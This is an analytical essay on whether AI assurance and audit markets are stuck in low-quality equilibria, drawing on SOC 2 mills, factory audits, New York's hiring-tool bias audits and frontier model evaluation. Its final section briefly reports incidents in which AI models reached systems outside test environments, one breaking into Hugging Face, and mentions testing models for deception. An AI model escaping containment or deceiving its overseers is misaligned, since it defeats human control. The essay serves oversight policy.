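So it takes only one careful customer in ten to make the mill a bad choice. But customers have to decide whether reading is worth the trouble. Suppose it takes $500 of staff time, and rejecting a supplier with a mill's report saves the customer $2,500 in expected losses. If a share *q* of reports come from mills, reading pays if

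2,500*q* > 500, which means *q* > 0.2.

When fewer than a fifth of reports come from mills, customers stop reading reports, which makes mills more attractive. When more than a fifth do, customers start reading again and mills lose business. The market therefore tends to hover around the point where a fifth of reports come from mills and a tenth of customers read reports, so mills never disappear even though neither side is making a mistake.

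Punishing companies more harshly when they are caught with a mill's report would not change this for long. If each rejection cost a company $40,000 instead of $20,000, only 5% of customers would need to read reports to deter companies from using mills. Customers would then read less, and the mills' share would return to a fifth. Making reports cheaper to read would help much more. If software could compare reports and flag copied conclusions for $50, reading would be worth the cost once 2% of reports came from mills.

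The calculation assumes that the customer bears the whole loss from bad security, but the customer often bears only part of it because the people whose data is leaked suffer most of the harm. If rejecting a mill's report saved the customer only $400, reading a report would never be worth $500, even if every report came from a mill.

#### Oversight bodies that don't compare the work

SOC 2 audits are subject to peer review, in which accounting firms check one another's work, usually every three years. Congress replaced this system for public-company audits after Enron. A reviewer who opens a single file can check whether it looks complete, but can't tell whether the firm reused its conclusions for a hundred other clients.

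The AICPA recognised this problem in May 2026, when it told peer reviewers that one SOC 2 file is often too few to review, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Where reviewers see warning signs, such as impossibly short timelines, they should pick several files, often about five, and compare them. If the audits have identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, they don't meet professional standards. This weakens the defence that similar reports merely reflect a common template, because the auditor still has to fit the tests to the client even when a template supplies the wording.

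Checking five files is much better than checking one, but five is still a small sample. If a firm copies all its reports, comparing any two will reveal it. If it copies 30% of them and does the rest properly, five randomly chosen files will include at least two copied ones only 47% of the time. At a firm that signs thousands of reports, one bad review could also go unnoticed among many good ones.

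New firms face even less scrutiny. Lema AI's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* points out that a firm can sell reports before its first review. A mill could earn its money in that period and then close or change its name. Lema AI sells software for checking suppliers, so it gains from doubts about SOC 2, but its argument follows from the timing of the reviews.

Responsibility for the checking is also split among several bodies. The accountant Blake Oliver notes in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that the AICPA, state boards and the SEC each cover part of the field, so it is unclear who protects private companies that rely on these reports. In *An open letter to AICPA and ISO accreditation bodies* (2026), Probo says that no firm has lost its licence over poor SOC 2 work despite repeated complaints. But Probo competes with Delve, and it may not know about complaints that regulators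 handle in private. Probo makes the same criticism of the accreditation bodies behind ISO 27001, a security certificate. Certificates for AI management systems depend on the same kind of accreditation.

### Are these markets coordination traps?

A coordination trap requires buyers who would want a deep audit if they could count on finding an expert, and most of the markets above lack such buyers.

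| Market | What the buyer gains from a deep check | What would happen if every provider were an expert | Closest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle emissions | Nothing, and perhaps a repair bill | Drivers would still look for an easy pass | Single low outcome |
| TRUSTe seals | Little, because visitors see the same seal | Dubious sites would still want a lenient certifier | Single low outcome |
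| SOC 2 reports | Sales to customers who read them, and warning of security faults | Little would change, since careful firms are already available | Careful firms and mills side by side |
| Factory audits | Warning of hazards, but a risk of losing orders | Auditors would find more, but factories might hide more | Depends on how brands respond |

Vehicle emissions testing is the clearest case. Garages already have the equipment and know how to use it, and drivers wouldn't want a stricter test even if there were more honest garages.

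SOC 2 is more encouraging because a company that wants a thorough examination can hire an established firm today, and some customers reward it for doing so. But mills can sell a similar-looking report to everyone else, and the resulting pressure on fees makes careful work harder to sell. If customers stopped reading the reports, the careful firms' only clients would be the few that wanted to know about their own faults.

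Factory audits come closest to a coordination trap. A factory might open its records to a skilled auditor if it expected the brand to help pay for repairs, and the brand might pay for a skilled auditor if it expected the factory to be open. But if the brand drops any factory with a bad report, the factory has a reason to hide its problems, and it will hide them more carefully from better auditors. Short and colleagues show that training affects what auditors report, but their study doesn't test how factories would respond if every auditor were well trained.

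### When oversight raised quality

In April 2013, seven months after the Karachi fire, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors had visited factories in the building, but their audits mainly covered working conditions, not structural safety. Clothing brands and unions then signed a legally binding agreement, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Engineers inspected more than 1,600 factories and published their findings, and the brands had to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs.

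By 2018 the Accord reported that factories had fixed more than 80% of the hazards found in the first inspections. This figure is self-reported, and the Bangladeshi government was changing its safety rules at the same time. But factories had installed fire doors and strengthened columns, which earlier audits had not led them to do. The Accord removed several of the conditions that protect certification mills, because anyone could read the reports and a factory could avoid the consequences of a bad one only by making the repairs.

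The AICPA says that closer supervision has worked in its own field as well. Since the mid-2010s it has had specialists re-examine some of the files that peer reviewers have checked, and it credits this programme with improving both the audits and the reviews, though it gives no figures. The US Department of Labor has figures for audits of pension and other employee benefit plans. These audits also come under peer review, and the department found major deficiencies in 39% of a sample for 2011 and 30% of a sample for 2020. The improvement is modest, and part of it may have come from inexperienced firms leaving the field.

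The department's first study, *Assessing the Quality of Employee Benefit Plan Audits* (2015), found a deficiency rate of about 76% among firms that audited only one or two plans a year and about 12% among firms that audited at least 100. So a firm that signs many reports may be either a mill or a specialist that has learned to do the work well. Reviewers can tell which only by comparing the files and checking whether the tests took place.

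## Does the AI assurance market for ordinary businesses show signs of a trap?

Ordinary businesses buy AI assurance for products such as hiring software, credit scoring and customer-service chatbots. There is little public data on what these audits cost or how thorough they are, so the evidence comes mostly from market counts, interviews and one city's law.

### The British market

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market. They employed about 12,500 people and added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, or about 24 people and £1.9 million per company. Many probably treat assurance as a sideline, since Groves and colleagues estimate that there are around 80 specialist firms.

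The government admitted that the quality of assurance services was unclear. People could already earn certificates of competence in AI assurance, but no organisation accredited by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) issued them. The government also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could do harm.

A year later, only part of this had changed. PECB (2026), a certification company, announced that on August 18, 2026 it became the first body accredited by UKAS to certify people who implement and audit AI management systems. The certificate covers knowledge of a management standard, so an employer can learn little from it about whether the holder could find a fault in a model. The latest market figures are still from 2024. According to *One year on* (2026), by the British technology trade association techUK,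 the sector still had no agreed competency framework and no professional body in September 2026, though a government-backed consortium was working on a framework.

### Why demand is weak

Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, co-hosted a workshop on assurance at a 2026 summit in Glasgow. Pratt, in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, reports that 52% of attendees named low demand as one of the biggest gaps. Asked which policies looked most promising for raising demand, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation and 41% chose more transparency, through registers of AI uses and incident reporting. Those shares represent 35 and 31 people, so a slightly different group of attendees could have reversed the order. The attendees had also chosen to come to a session on assurance, and some of them sell it, so their customers might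 explain the low demand differently.

Pratt lists several reasons why demand has stalled. Regulators have not made clear what they expect, companies know little about assurance or the risks of new systems, and they worry about exposing trade secrets. Each of these can occur without a trap. A company that doesn't know its system is risky would turn down a deep audit even if every provider were an expert.

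Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* comes closer to describing a trap, because it expects demand to grow as quality rises across the sector. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* says that nobody can take trust in assurers for granted, and recommends public registers of assurers and the publication of disciplinary cases. If buyers stay away because they doubt the providers, and providers don't improve because buyers stay away, neither demand nor quality will rise. But the trap depends on how many buyers would pay for a deeper audit from a provider they trusted, and a workshop poll can't measure that.

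For *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024), the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together four British regulators, interviewed assurance providers about their clients. Many providers said clients came to them mainly for the sake of reputation. A client who wants a better reputation will pay for a deeper audit only if outsiders can recognise that it is deeper. Larger providers were more likely to do a full technical audit, while smaller, less experienced ones often did a more hands-off check of governance.

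Providers also told the DRCF that they had trouble getting access to clients' systems, partly because some clients put launching the product ahead of reviewing it. Some providers got around this by placing their own staff in the client's team, or by having the client write audit access into its contract with the software supplier. This suggests that a determined provider can sometimes get deep access without waiting for the whole market to change.

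#### Can buyers recognise a good provider?

Certificates for individual auditors could help buyers choose, but the 15 professionals and experts whom Groves and colleagues interviewed had doubts about them. One said that some certificates reflect real ability and others only look nice, but "it's hard to know which". Experienced auditors already have clients and see little reason to take a course. If they don't get certified, a certificate might become a sign of a beginner, much as TRUSTe's privacy seal became a sign of a dubious website.

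The organisations that train auditors may make this worse by competing to offer certificates that are cheaper and quicker to earn. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) warn of this risk in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, but they don't show that it has happened.

The public is even less able to reward good assurance. Groves and colleagues cite a UK survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must be certified before they reach the market. People who believe this have little reason to ask how thoroughly a product was tested.

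### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's law on hiring and promotion tools is the best-documented case, because employers have to publish a summary of each year's bias audit. The law took effect in July 2023.

The auditor has to report how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor reports how often each group scores above the median. The auditor calculates impact ratios from these rates, but may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. The law doesn't require results by age or disability.

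An auditor must have no financial stake in the tool or the employer, but needs no licence or particular qualifications. According to *Auditing Work* (2024), an interview study of the law, this left employers and auditors to decide who counted as an auditor. Some employers had another department of their own company do the audit.

The law also sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can post a ratio of 0.5 and carry on using the tool.

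Employers even decide whether the law applies to them. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the city's rules limit this to cases where the tool's output is the only factor in a decision, is the most important factor or overrides other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and disagree about whether they need an audit.

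#### Few employers posted audits

*Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because an employer with no audit on its website may be breaking it, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may not use such a tool. Some employers stopped using such tools because of the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*.

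A longer search had similar results. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) looked for every audit posted between July 2023 and early November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports by 11 auditors. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, although an industry report found that over 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, but it seems unlikely that nearly all of it does.

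#### What the audits contained

Of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found, three-quarters used data from real applicants and another 16% used test data, which the law allows when there is too little real data. Some of the test data had applicant scores produced by a random number generator, and some gave every group the same selection rate. We can learn almost nothing from audits like these about how a tool treats real people.

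Even real data had large gaps. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and in several audits this information was missing for more than half of applicants. In the hiring example, the tool passed 200 of 500 men and 190 of 500 women, for an impact ratio of 0.95. Suppose it also assessed 300 women who did not state their sex. If it rejected them all, counting them would lower the rate for women to 190/800, or about 24%, and the ratio to 0.59. If it passed them all, counting them would raise the ratio to 1.53.

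Gerchick and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that this is an extreme case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group. When they assumed the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure was 28%.

The auditors did publish unwelcome results. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8, which would be surprising if every auditor were a certification mill. But one auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards, and the researchers found no published case of it failing anyone. Employers with the worst results may also have kept them private.

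#### What the auditors said

*Auditing Work* draws on interviews with 16 practitioners and experts in the second half of 2023. Many of their difficulties arose because the law requires the employer to get an audit, but the data often belongs to the vendor, which has no duty to help. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process. Others said that confidentiality agreements had kept them from getting the data they needed.

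The rules on choosing data were also loose. One auditor said that a dishonest firm could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on applicants' sex and assumed that half were women because half the country is.

A coordination trap can arise only if effort on one side makes effort on the other more worthwhile, and the study contains some direct evidence of this. One interviewee could not do a better audit until clients managed their data better. Another said that clients who had shared little data gave full access once the first results revealed a problem. These remarks come from only two people, but they suggest that at least some buyers respond when an auditor shows what a closer look can find.

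Other remarks suggest that the market offers little reward for thorough audits. Clients asked whether an audit was a good use of money. Two interviewees said advising companies on responsible AI paid better than helping them through the audit. A provider with skilled staff would then have reason to assign them to advice and keep the audits simple.

#### Enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 potential breaches where the city had found one. The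 Comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), explains that the city had particular trouble when an employer did not disclose its use of AI or post an audit, and these are the employers that most need checking.

The city has promised to carry out most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI is one of the busiest auditors under the law and would gain from stricter enforcement.

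Fines run from $500 to $1,500 a day, but weak enforcement could make ignoring the law cheaper than almost any audit. Suppose the city reviews one covered employer in 100 each year, notices one breach in 17, and fines each employer it catches $500 a day for a full year. The fine would be $182,500, but ignoring the law would cost an employer only about $107 a year on average.

An employer that does comply has little reason to want a deep audit. One interviewee in *Auditing Work* pointed out that a published audit could be used as evidence in a lawsuit. In the hiring example, a document review gave an impact ratio of 0.95, while an auditor who counted whom recruiters contacted found 0.5. An employer that only wanted to comply would pay more for the second audit and have a worse number to publish. These incentives lead to the single low outcome, and training every auditor in New York would not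 change it.

The minimum audit may also become very cheap. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their audit firm, Eticas, built to run the tests the law requires. If a client needs only a table of ratios, a firm with a team of specialists can't charge much more than a firm with a good program.

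Even so, some employers seem to have bought more than the minimum. Lam and colleagues at BABL AI treat checks of governance and risk as prerequisites for a rigorous bias test, although the law requires neither. BABL AI produced 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found. This is only about seven reports, but it suggests a more demanding auditor can find clients even under this law.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

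A business that wants to show it handles AI responsibly can seek certification against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. The certifier attests that the company has an organised way of managing AI, including leadership, risk management, operational controls and regular reviews of how well these work. The hiring-tool vendor might show the certifier its bias policy, a list of risks with someone responsible for each, and minutes of the meetings that reviewed them, but the certifier doesn't have to test whether the software treats women fairly.

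Good management should make faults less likely, but the standard is flexible. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees said it was possible to meet some of its criteria "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount". Other participants thought the standard so general that two providers working in finance might interpret it differently. A company that did very little would receive the same certificate as one that did an enormous amount, so if customers can't see the difference, the second company gets no extra credit for its work.

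#### Who checks the certifiers?

Accreditation has moved quickly since the UK government described it as a pilot in 2025. According to UKAS, seven certifiers were close to UKAS accreditation in September that year and 12 more were applying. In November, ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* (2025) reported that BSI, the British standards organisation, was the first to receive it. ISOQAR followed by March 2026, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026), and LRQA has also announced its accreditation. UKAS has since ended the pilot and now handles applications routinely.

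UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* describes two further standards on which the accreditation is based. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets general requirements for the competence, impartiality and consistency of certifiers. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, adds requirements for those that audit AI management systems. During the pilot, UKAS assessors also watched certifiers at work in Britain, the United States, China and India.

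Watching an audit is a better safeguard than reading the certifier's procedures, as the oversight body mostly did before the Karachi factory fire. But certifiers know when they are being watched, and may be less careful at other times. Accreditation also can't make a certificate cover more than the standard does.

Companies can choose an unaccredited certifier unless a customer or contract requires an accredited one. The press release *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001* mentions fears of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI profits from those fears, but they are reasonable, given how SOC 2 reports and privacy seals turned out.

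### The optimists' case

Optimists think the market will improve as businesses learn what they need. techUK says that investors now ask for evidence of assurance before investing, that insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and that purchasing departments increasingly write AI governance into contracts. If so, relying parties are starting to reward assurance with money, which would remove one of the main causes of a single low outcome. But techUK represents the industry and gives no figures for how often any of this happens.

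Some of Groves and colleagues' interviewees had seen such incentives at work. A large consulting firm asked a supplier to go through an intensive certification process, and the certificate then helped the supplier win work from the firm's competitors. Two interviewees thought the market was better developed in regulated industries, and one of them said auditors were finding plenty of work in banking, healthcare and manufacturing. Another said that audited AI performs better. A company that believes this has a reason to pay for a deep audit even if no outsider reads the report.

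One interviewee with a background in AI auditing pointed to the car industry. Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959, tested it in crashes and let other manufacturers use the design. The rest of the industry adopted it, and governments later made seat belts compulsory. The comparison makes AI assurance look somewhat more promising than it is, because drivers can see a seat belt and researchers can count road deaths. Applicants rejected by a biased tool don't see the fault or the audit that missed it.

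The growth figures are impressive but less relevant, because they don't measure quality. The UK government thinks the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if businesses overcome the barriers to adopting AI, which would require growth of about 30% a year. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* repeats that forecast and quotes a techUK director who expects six-fold growth in a decade, about a third as much as the government forecasts. In a survey by BSI (2026), which sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification, 26% of organisations said they were taking steps to align with the standard. These figures suggest that companies will buy more assurance, but a provider can grow even when its work is poor. The audit firm BF Borgers more than doubled its client list while inspectors found every audit they reviewed deficient.

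### Three readings of the evidence

The evidence fits a coordination trap in some respects. Providers lack staff with the full range of skills, clients withhold access, and Partnership on AI expects better quality to increase demand. A few clients have given more access after an auditor found something.

But few people would complain about a shortage of experts if the market had settled into a trap like a low-skills equilibrium. British providers do complain, and techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) says that there is demand for assurance but no profession that can deliver it credibly. Research for the UK government found that providers train auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use. So providers are investing in skills, though perhaps only as much as a shallow audit requires.

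Groves and colleagues note that demand for independent assurance has lagged behind supply, whereas other observers see a shortage of experts. Both may be right if a few clients in regulated industries compete for specialists while most companies want a simple certificate. The shortage would then exist only at the expensive end of the market.

The audit market under Local Law 144 looks much more like one with a single, low-quality outcome. Employers gain nothing from a deep audit and may be hurt by one. The published audits also show few signs of learning. Of the 25 reports from 2023 that Gerchick and colleagues found, only 13 had a follow-up in 2024, and almost all of those used the same auditor and the same type of data. One year is a short time, but the law gives employers no reason to behave differently in later years unless the city enforces it better or demands more.

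ISO/IEC 42001 certification best fits the idea of a young market. The standard is three years old, and UKAS accredited the first certifier only about a year ago. Certifiers may well become more skilled as they see more companies. But a young market can still be heading for a single low-quality outcome. If customers ask only whether a supplier has the certificate, certifiers will have little reason to examine suppliers closely, as happened with website seals.

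A coordination trap is most likely among banks, hospitals and other buyers that would suffer directly from a faulty system. They have their own reasons to want a deep audit, so if they don't buy one, the reason could be doubts about the providers. This is hard to check because their audits are mostly private, and New York's public audits come from a very different kind of buyer.

#### Data that would separate the readings

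Better data on a few ordinary business matters would help a lot, because the three readings predict different patterns.

| | Coordination trap | Single low outcome | Young market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Clients pay more for a provider they know is expert, but such providers are rare | Clients won't pay more even for a known expert | Experienced providers charge a growing premium |
| Hours on similar systems | Few, except when an expert meets a prepared client | Few, and falling towards the minimum | Rising as providers learn what to check |
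| Failure rates | Experts report more faults and keep their clients | Auditors who report faults lose clients | Auditors report more faults until clients learn to fix them first |
| Staff training | Providers would train people if clients ordered deep audits in advance | Trained staff end up checking documents | Spending per auditor rises each year |

None of these figures is reliable alone. A provider that automates its tests may need fewer hours for an equally deep audit. A low failure rate may mean that auditors miss faults, or that the products are good.

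Failure rates also take a long time to collect. In the earlier example, deep audits found serious faults in 8% of tools and shallow audits found them in 2%. Telling those rates apart with reasonable confidence would take about 200 audits of each kind, and New York's law produced only 116 public audits in its first 16 months. Planting a known fault in a tool and asking auditors to check the tool would be quicker. Deep auditors would find about eight in ten planted faults and shallow auditors about two in ten, so a dozen tests of each provider would reveal a large difference.

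Planted faults would show how deep the audits are, but not why. To find out why, a government or charity could recruit vendors that are about to buy an audit and offer a random half of them one at the ordinary price from a specialist team with a proven record. If the market is in a coordination trap, many of the vendors that get the offer would prepare deeper access, because they would have an auditor who could use it. If the market can only settle at low quality, they would hand over the same documents as the other vendors.

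## Is the evaluation of frontier AI developers different?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, are very different customers from an employer that needs a bias audit of its hiring software. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google employ people who test models every day and can tell a good evaluation from a poor one. Frontier developers are also few, and outsiders need their permission to examine their models closely. Some of the organisations that evaluate them are funded by donations or public money instead of fees.

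METR, a Californian non-profit, tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own and what harm they could do. Apollo Research, a British organisation, specialises in testing whether models deceive the people who use and train them. Several governments have their own institutes for testing AI. Nine countries and the European Union work together on methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes outside evaluators as crucial to the trusted adoption of advanced AI.

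### Buyers who can judge the work

Developers test their own models before any outsider does. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, describes the process in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). Internal teams first assess a model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards. The companies then bring in outsiders "where appropriate" to confirm results, add independence or supply extra expertise. In a voluntary system, the developer decides when outside assessment is appropriate.

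In the earlier worked example, buyers couldn't tell which providers had specialist teams, so they had to choose at random. Frontier developers rarely have that problem. They could also easily afford the £1.2 million a year that a team cost in the example, so one developer could pay for an expert evaluator without waiting for the others. If such a company still commissions shallow work, a coordination trap probably isn't the reason. Qualified people may be scarce, or the company may not want a deeper evaluation.

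A developer can have commercial reasons not to want a deep evaluation. Suppose the evaluation has a 20% chance of finding a fault serious enough to delay a release, and the delay would cost the developer $50 million. If the developer released the model with the fault, the incident would cost it $30 million and other people $200 million. On average, the evaluation costs the developer $10 million in delays and saves it $6 million, so it would rather not have the evaluation. When other people's losses are included, the same evaluation saves $46 million on average and still costs $10 million.

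Other developers may want a thorough evaluation but prefer to keep the detailed findings private. An evaluator could spend months inside a company, give its engineers a frank report and publish only two pages. The company would learn what it needed to know, but customers and insurers couldn't tell the evaluation from a shallow one.

Government testing can have the same drawback, because classified tests give the public little reason to trust one developer more than another, even if they are very thorough. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (June 2026) requires US agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyberattacks and related work. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates asked the president to publish the voluntary framework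 for reviewing frontier models that accompanies the order.

### Donors and access

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR has said it takes no funding from frontier developers. Donations let an evaluator hire specialists before anyone has ordered a deep evaluation, which a provider in a coordination trap can't afford to do. Donations can also keep an evaluator in business after a developer takes offence at its findings, although donors have their own views about which risks matter.

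The frontier market has developed roughly as one would expect if this kind of push worked. Evaluators built up expertise with donated money, and by September 2026 the heads of several large AI companies were calling for outside evaluators to work inside their offices. But in the preceding months, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside a test environment. Those incidents, rather than the availability of better evaluators, may have changed the companies' minds.

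An evaluator that takes no fees still depends on the developer for access. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments use only public information and products that anyone can try. An evaluator needs the developer's permission to examine more than that. For example, only OpenAI can grant access to the internals of an OpenAI model.

Suppose donors give an evaluator $8 million a year because it can examine unreleased models from four developers, and they would give $2 million less if one developer stopped cooperating. If a harsh report on a developer has a 25% chance of ending that developer's cooperation, publishing it costs the evaluator an average of $500,000 a year. An auditor certain to lose a $500,000 annual contract would be under the same pressure.

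The pressure on evaluators to soften their criticism is weaker if everyone can see what access they have. A developer that shut out METR after a critical report would have to explain itself to customers and politicians. But a developer can retaliate less visibly by granting access a week later or supplying fewer documents. Because there are only a few developers to study, an evaluator can't easily replace an uncooperative one.

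### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor does | Is it possible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and reports mainly on a particular system | Yes, it is the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
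| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted about the company's systems and processes | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

For example, a developer might claim that its model won't help anyone attack a power grid. At AAL-1, the auditor might question the version the company supplied and report how often it refused to answer. At AAL-2, the auditor might also interview staff and read internal records, and discover that some employees use a version without the safeguards. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to be able to tell whether the company had supplied a safer model than the one it runs.

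Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for all frontier AI, but they also call it the peak of current practice. They are therefore asking the whole industry to match today's best evaluations. They know the work well but aren't neutral. Brundage runs AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier auditing, and his many co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research.

The levels could help with the lemons problem. If reports carried a level, an insurer could charge developers less for reaching AAL-2 without understanding how the auditor tested the model, which would give developers a reason to pay for that level. But a careless auditor can also label a report AAL-2, so the label is useful only if someone checks that the auditor's work justifies it. This is why Brundage and colleagues also want an oversight body for auditors.

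An AAL-2 audit is also demanding for the company, because it covers how the company protects its models from theft, how it uses AI internally and how its managers make decisions about safety. A developer could easily satisfy itself that its model is safe without any of this, so outsiders get most of the extra value. Like the buyer of a hiring audit, the developer may not be willing to pay for that value unless outsiders give it a reason to.

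### What developers do with the findings

Deep evaluations do little good if the company ignores them. The best evidence on this is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard collected 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classed 211 as evidence of a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer, and 179 met their criteria for a significant risk.

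They then looked for a public response from the company. A response counted only if it was specific (such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access), in proportion to the risk, and explicitly linked by the company to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

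These figures are a poor measure of how many faults developers fixed. A company may fix a fault without saying who found it, especially if announcing the weakness would help attackers. If developers had quietly fixed half of the 154, the response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. Public reports may also omit faults that an evaluator reported in confidence and the developer fixed before release. On the other hand, some of the 25 documented responses may not have worked.

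The study shows that outsiders rarely see evidence that an evaluation made a difference. Customers have almost no way to tell whether a developer takes its evaluators seriously. A developer that acts on every finding therefore looks much like one that ignores them, and it earns little credit for the effort.

Developers disagree about how much power an evaluator should have. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares two proposals that came out eight days apart. The evaluator in OpenAI's proposal can't block a model's release. Anthropic proposed government testing similar to aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse a release.

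### Evaluators inside the company

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve AI more slowly. To let outsiders confirm a slowdown, he proposed that developers embed outside evaluators, who would work inside the company alongside its staff. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes the terms Amodei offered at Anthropic. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft made similar calls.

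Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, but also the heads of several evaluation organisations that could be hired to do the evaluations. The conditions go further than Anthropic's offer in some respects.

| | Anthropic's offer | The forum's conditions |
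|---|---|---|
| Access | Comparable to the company's own risk teams | Equivalent to highly privileged employees, including the same offices and private conversations with staff |
| Publication | Evaluators may publish their findings | Evaluators may also publish their methods, their access and the terms of the work |
| What the company may redact | Security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Only what would harm critical interests in intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety, and only through a time-limited process |

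Legal privilege is the most important difference in the last row. When something goes wrong at a large company, its lawyers often run the internal investigation, and their work may be privileged. The company could then have a right to remove the most revealing part of an evaluator's report.

The forum also wants each developer to host several evaluation organisations and let them say where they disagree. Evaluators should have direct contact with the board, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. They shouldn't have other significant business with the company or accept payment that depends on their findings. The conditions don't rule out an ordinary fee from the developer.

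Embedding makes evaluators better informed, but perhaps also more sympathetic to the developer. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. But he worries that auditors who go drinking with the staff on Fridays will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The factory audits described earlier suggest that these concerns are justified, since teams reported fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before.

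Hosting several organisations, as the forum wants, would help with this. An evaluator who goes easy on friends would run a greater risk of being exposed, because a rival might publish the same fault. The developer would also find it harder to retaliate, because if it shut out one of four evaluators, the other three could report it.

#### The AEF-1 standard

The forum has also produced AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum terms for outside evaluations, such as the evaluators' independence and access, but doesn't specify which tests they should run. The forum names Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters. All three are evaluators, so we can't infer from the list how many developers would routinely agree to such terms.

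A shared standard is most useful to evaluators when they negotiate with developers, because it can easily solve a small coordination problem among the evaluators. Suppose a developer wants the right to edit a report and four evaluators are competing for the work. Each might give in for fear that another will. If all four have publicly committed to AEF-1, each can refuse without expecting to lose the job to the others.

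But a fifth provider that hasn't adopted the standard could still accept the developer's terms. Relying parties would have to notice that its report lacked the AEF-1 terms and trust it less. AEF-1 also can't guarantee skill, because an evaluator with complete editorial freedom could still run the wrong tests.

### Whom should anyone believe?

The people who know most about frontier models often have ties to the companies that make them. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, and METR investigated. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation had ended. An employee had also recently left Anthropic to work at METR.

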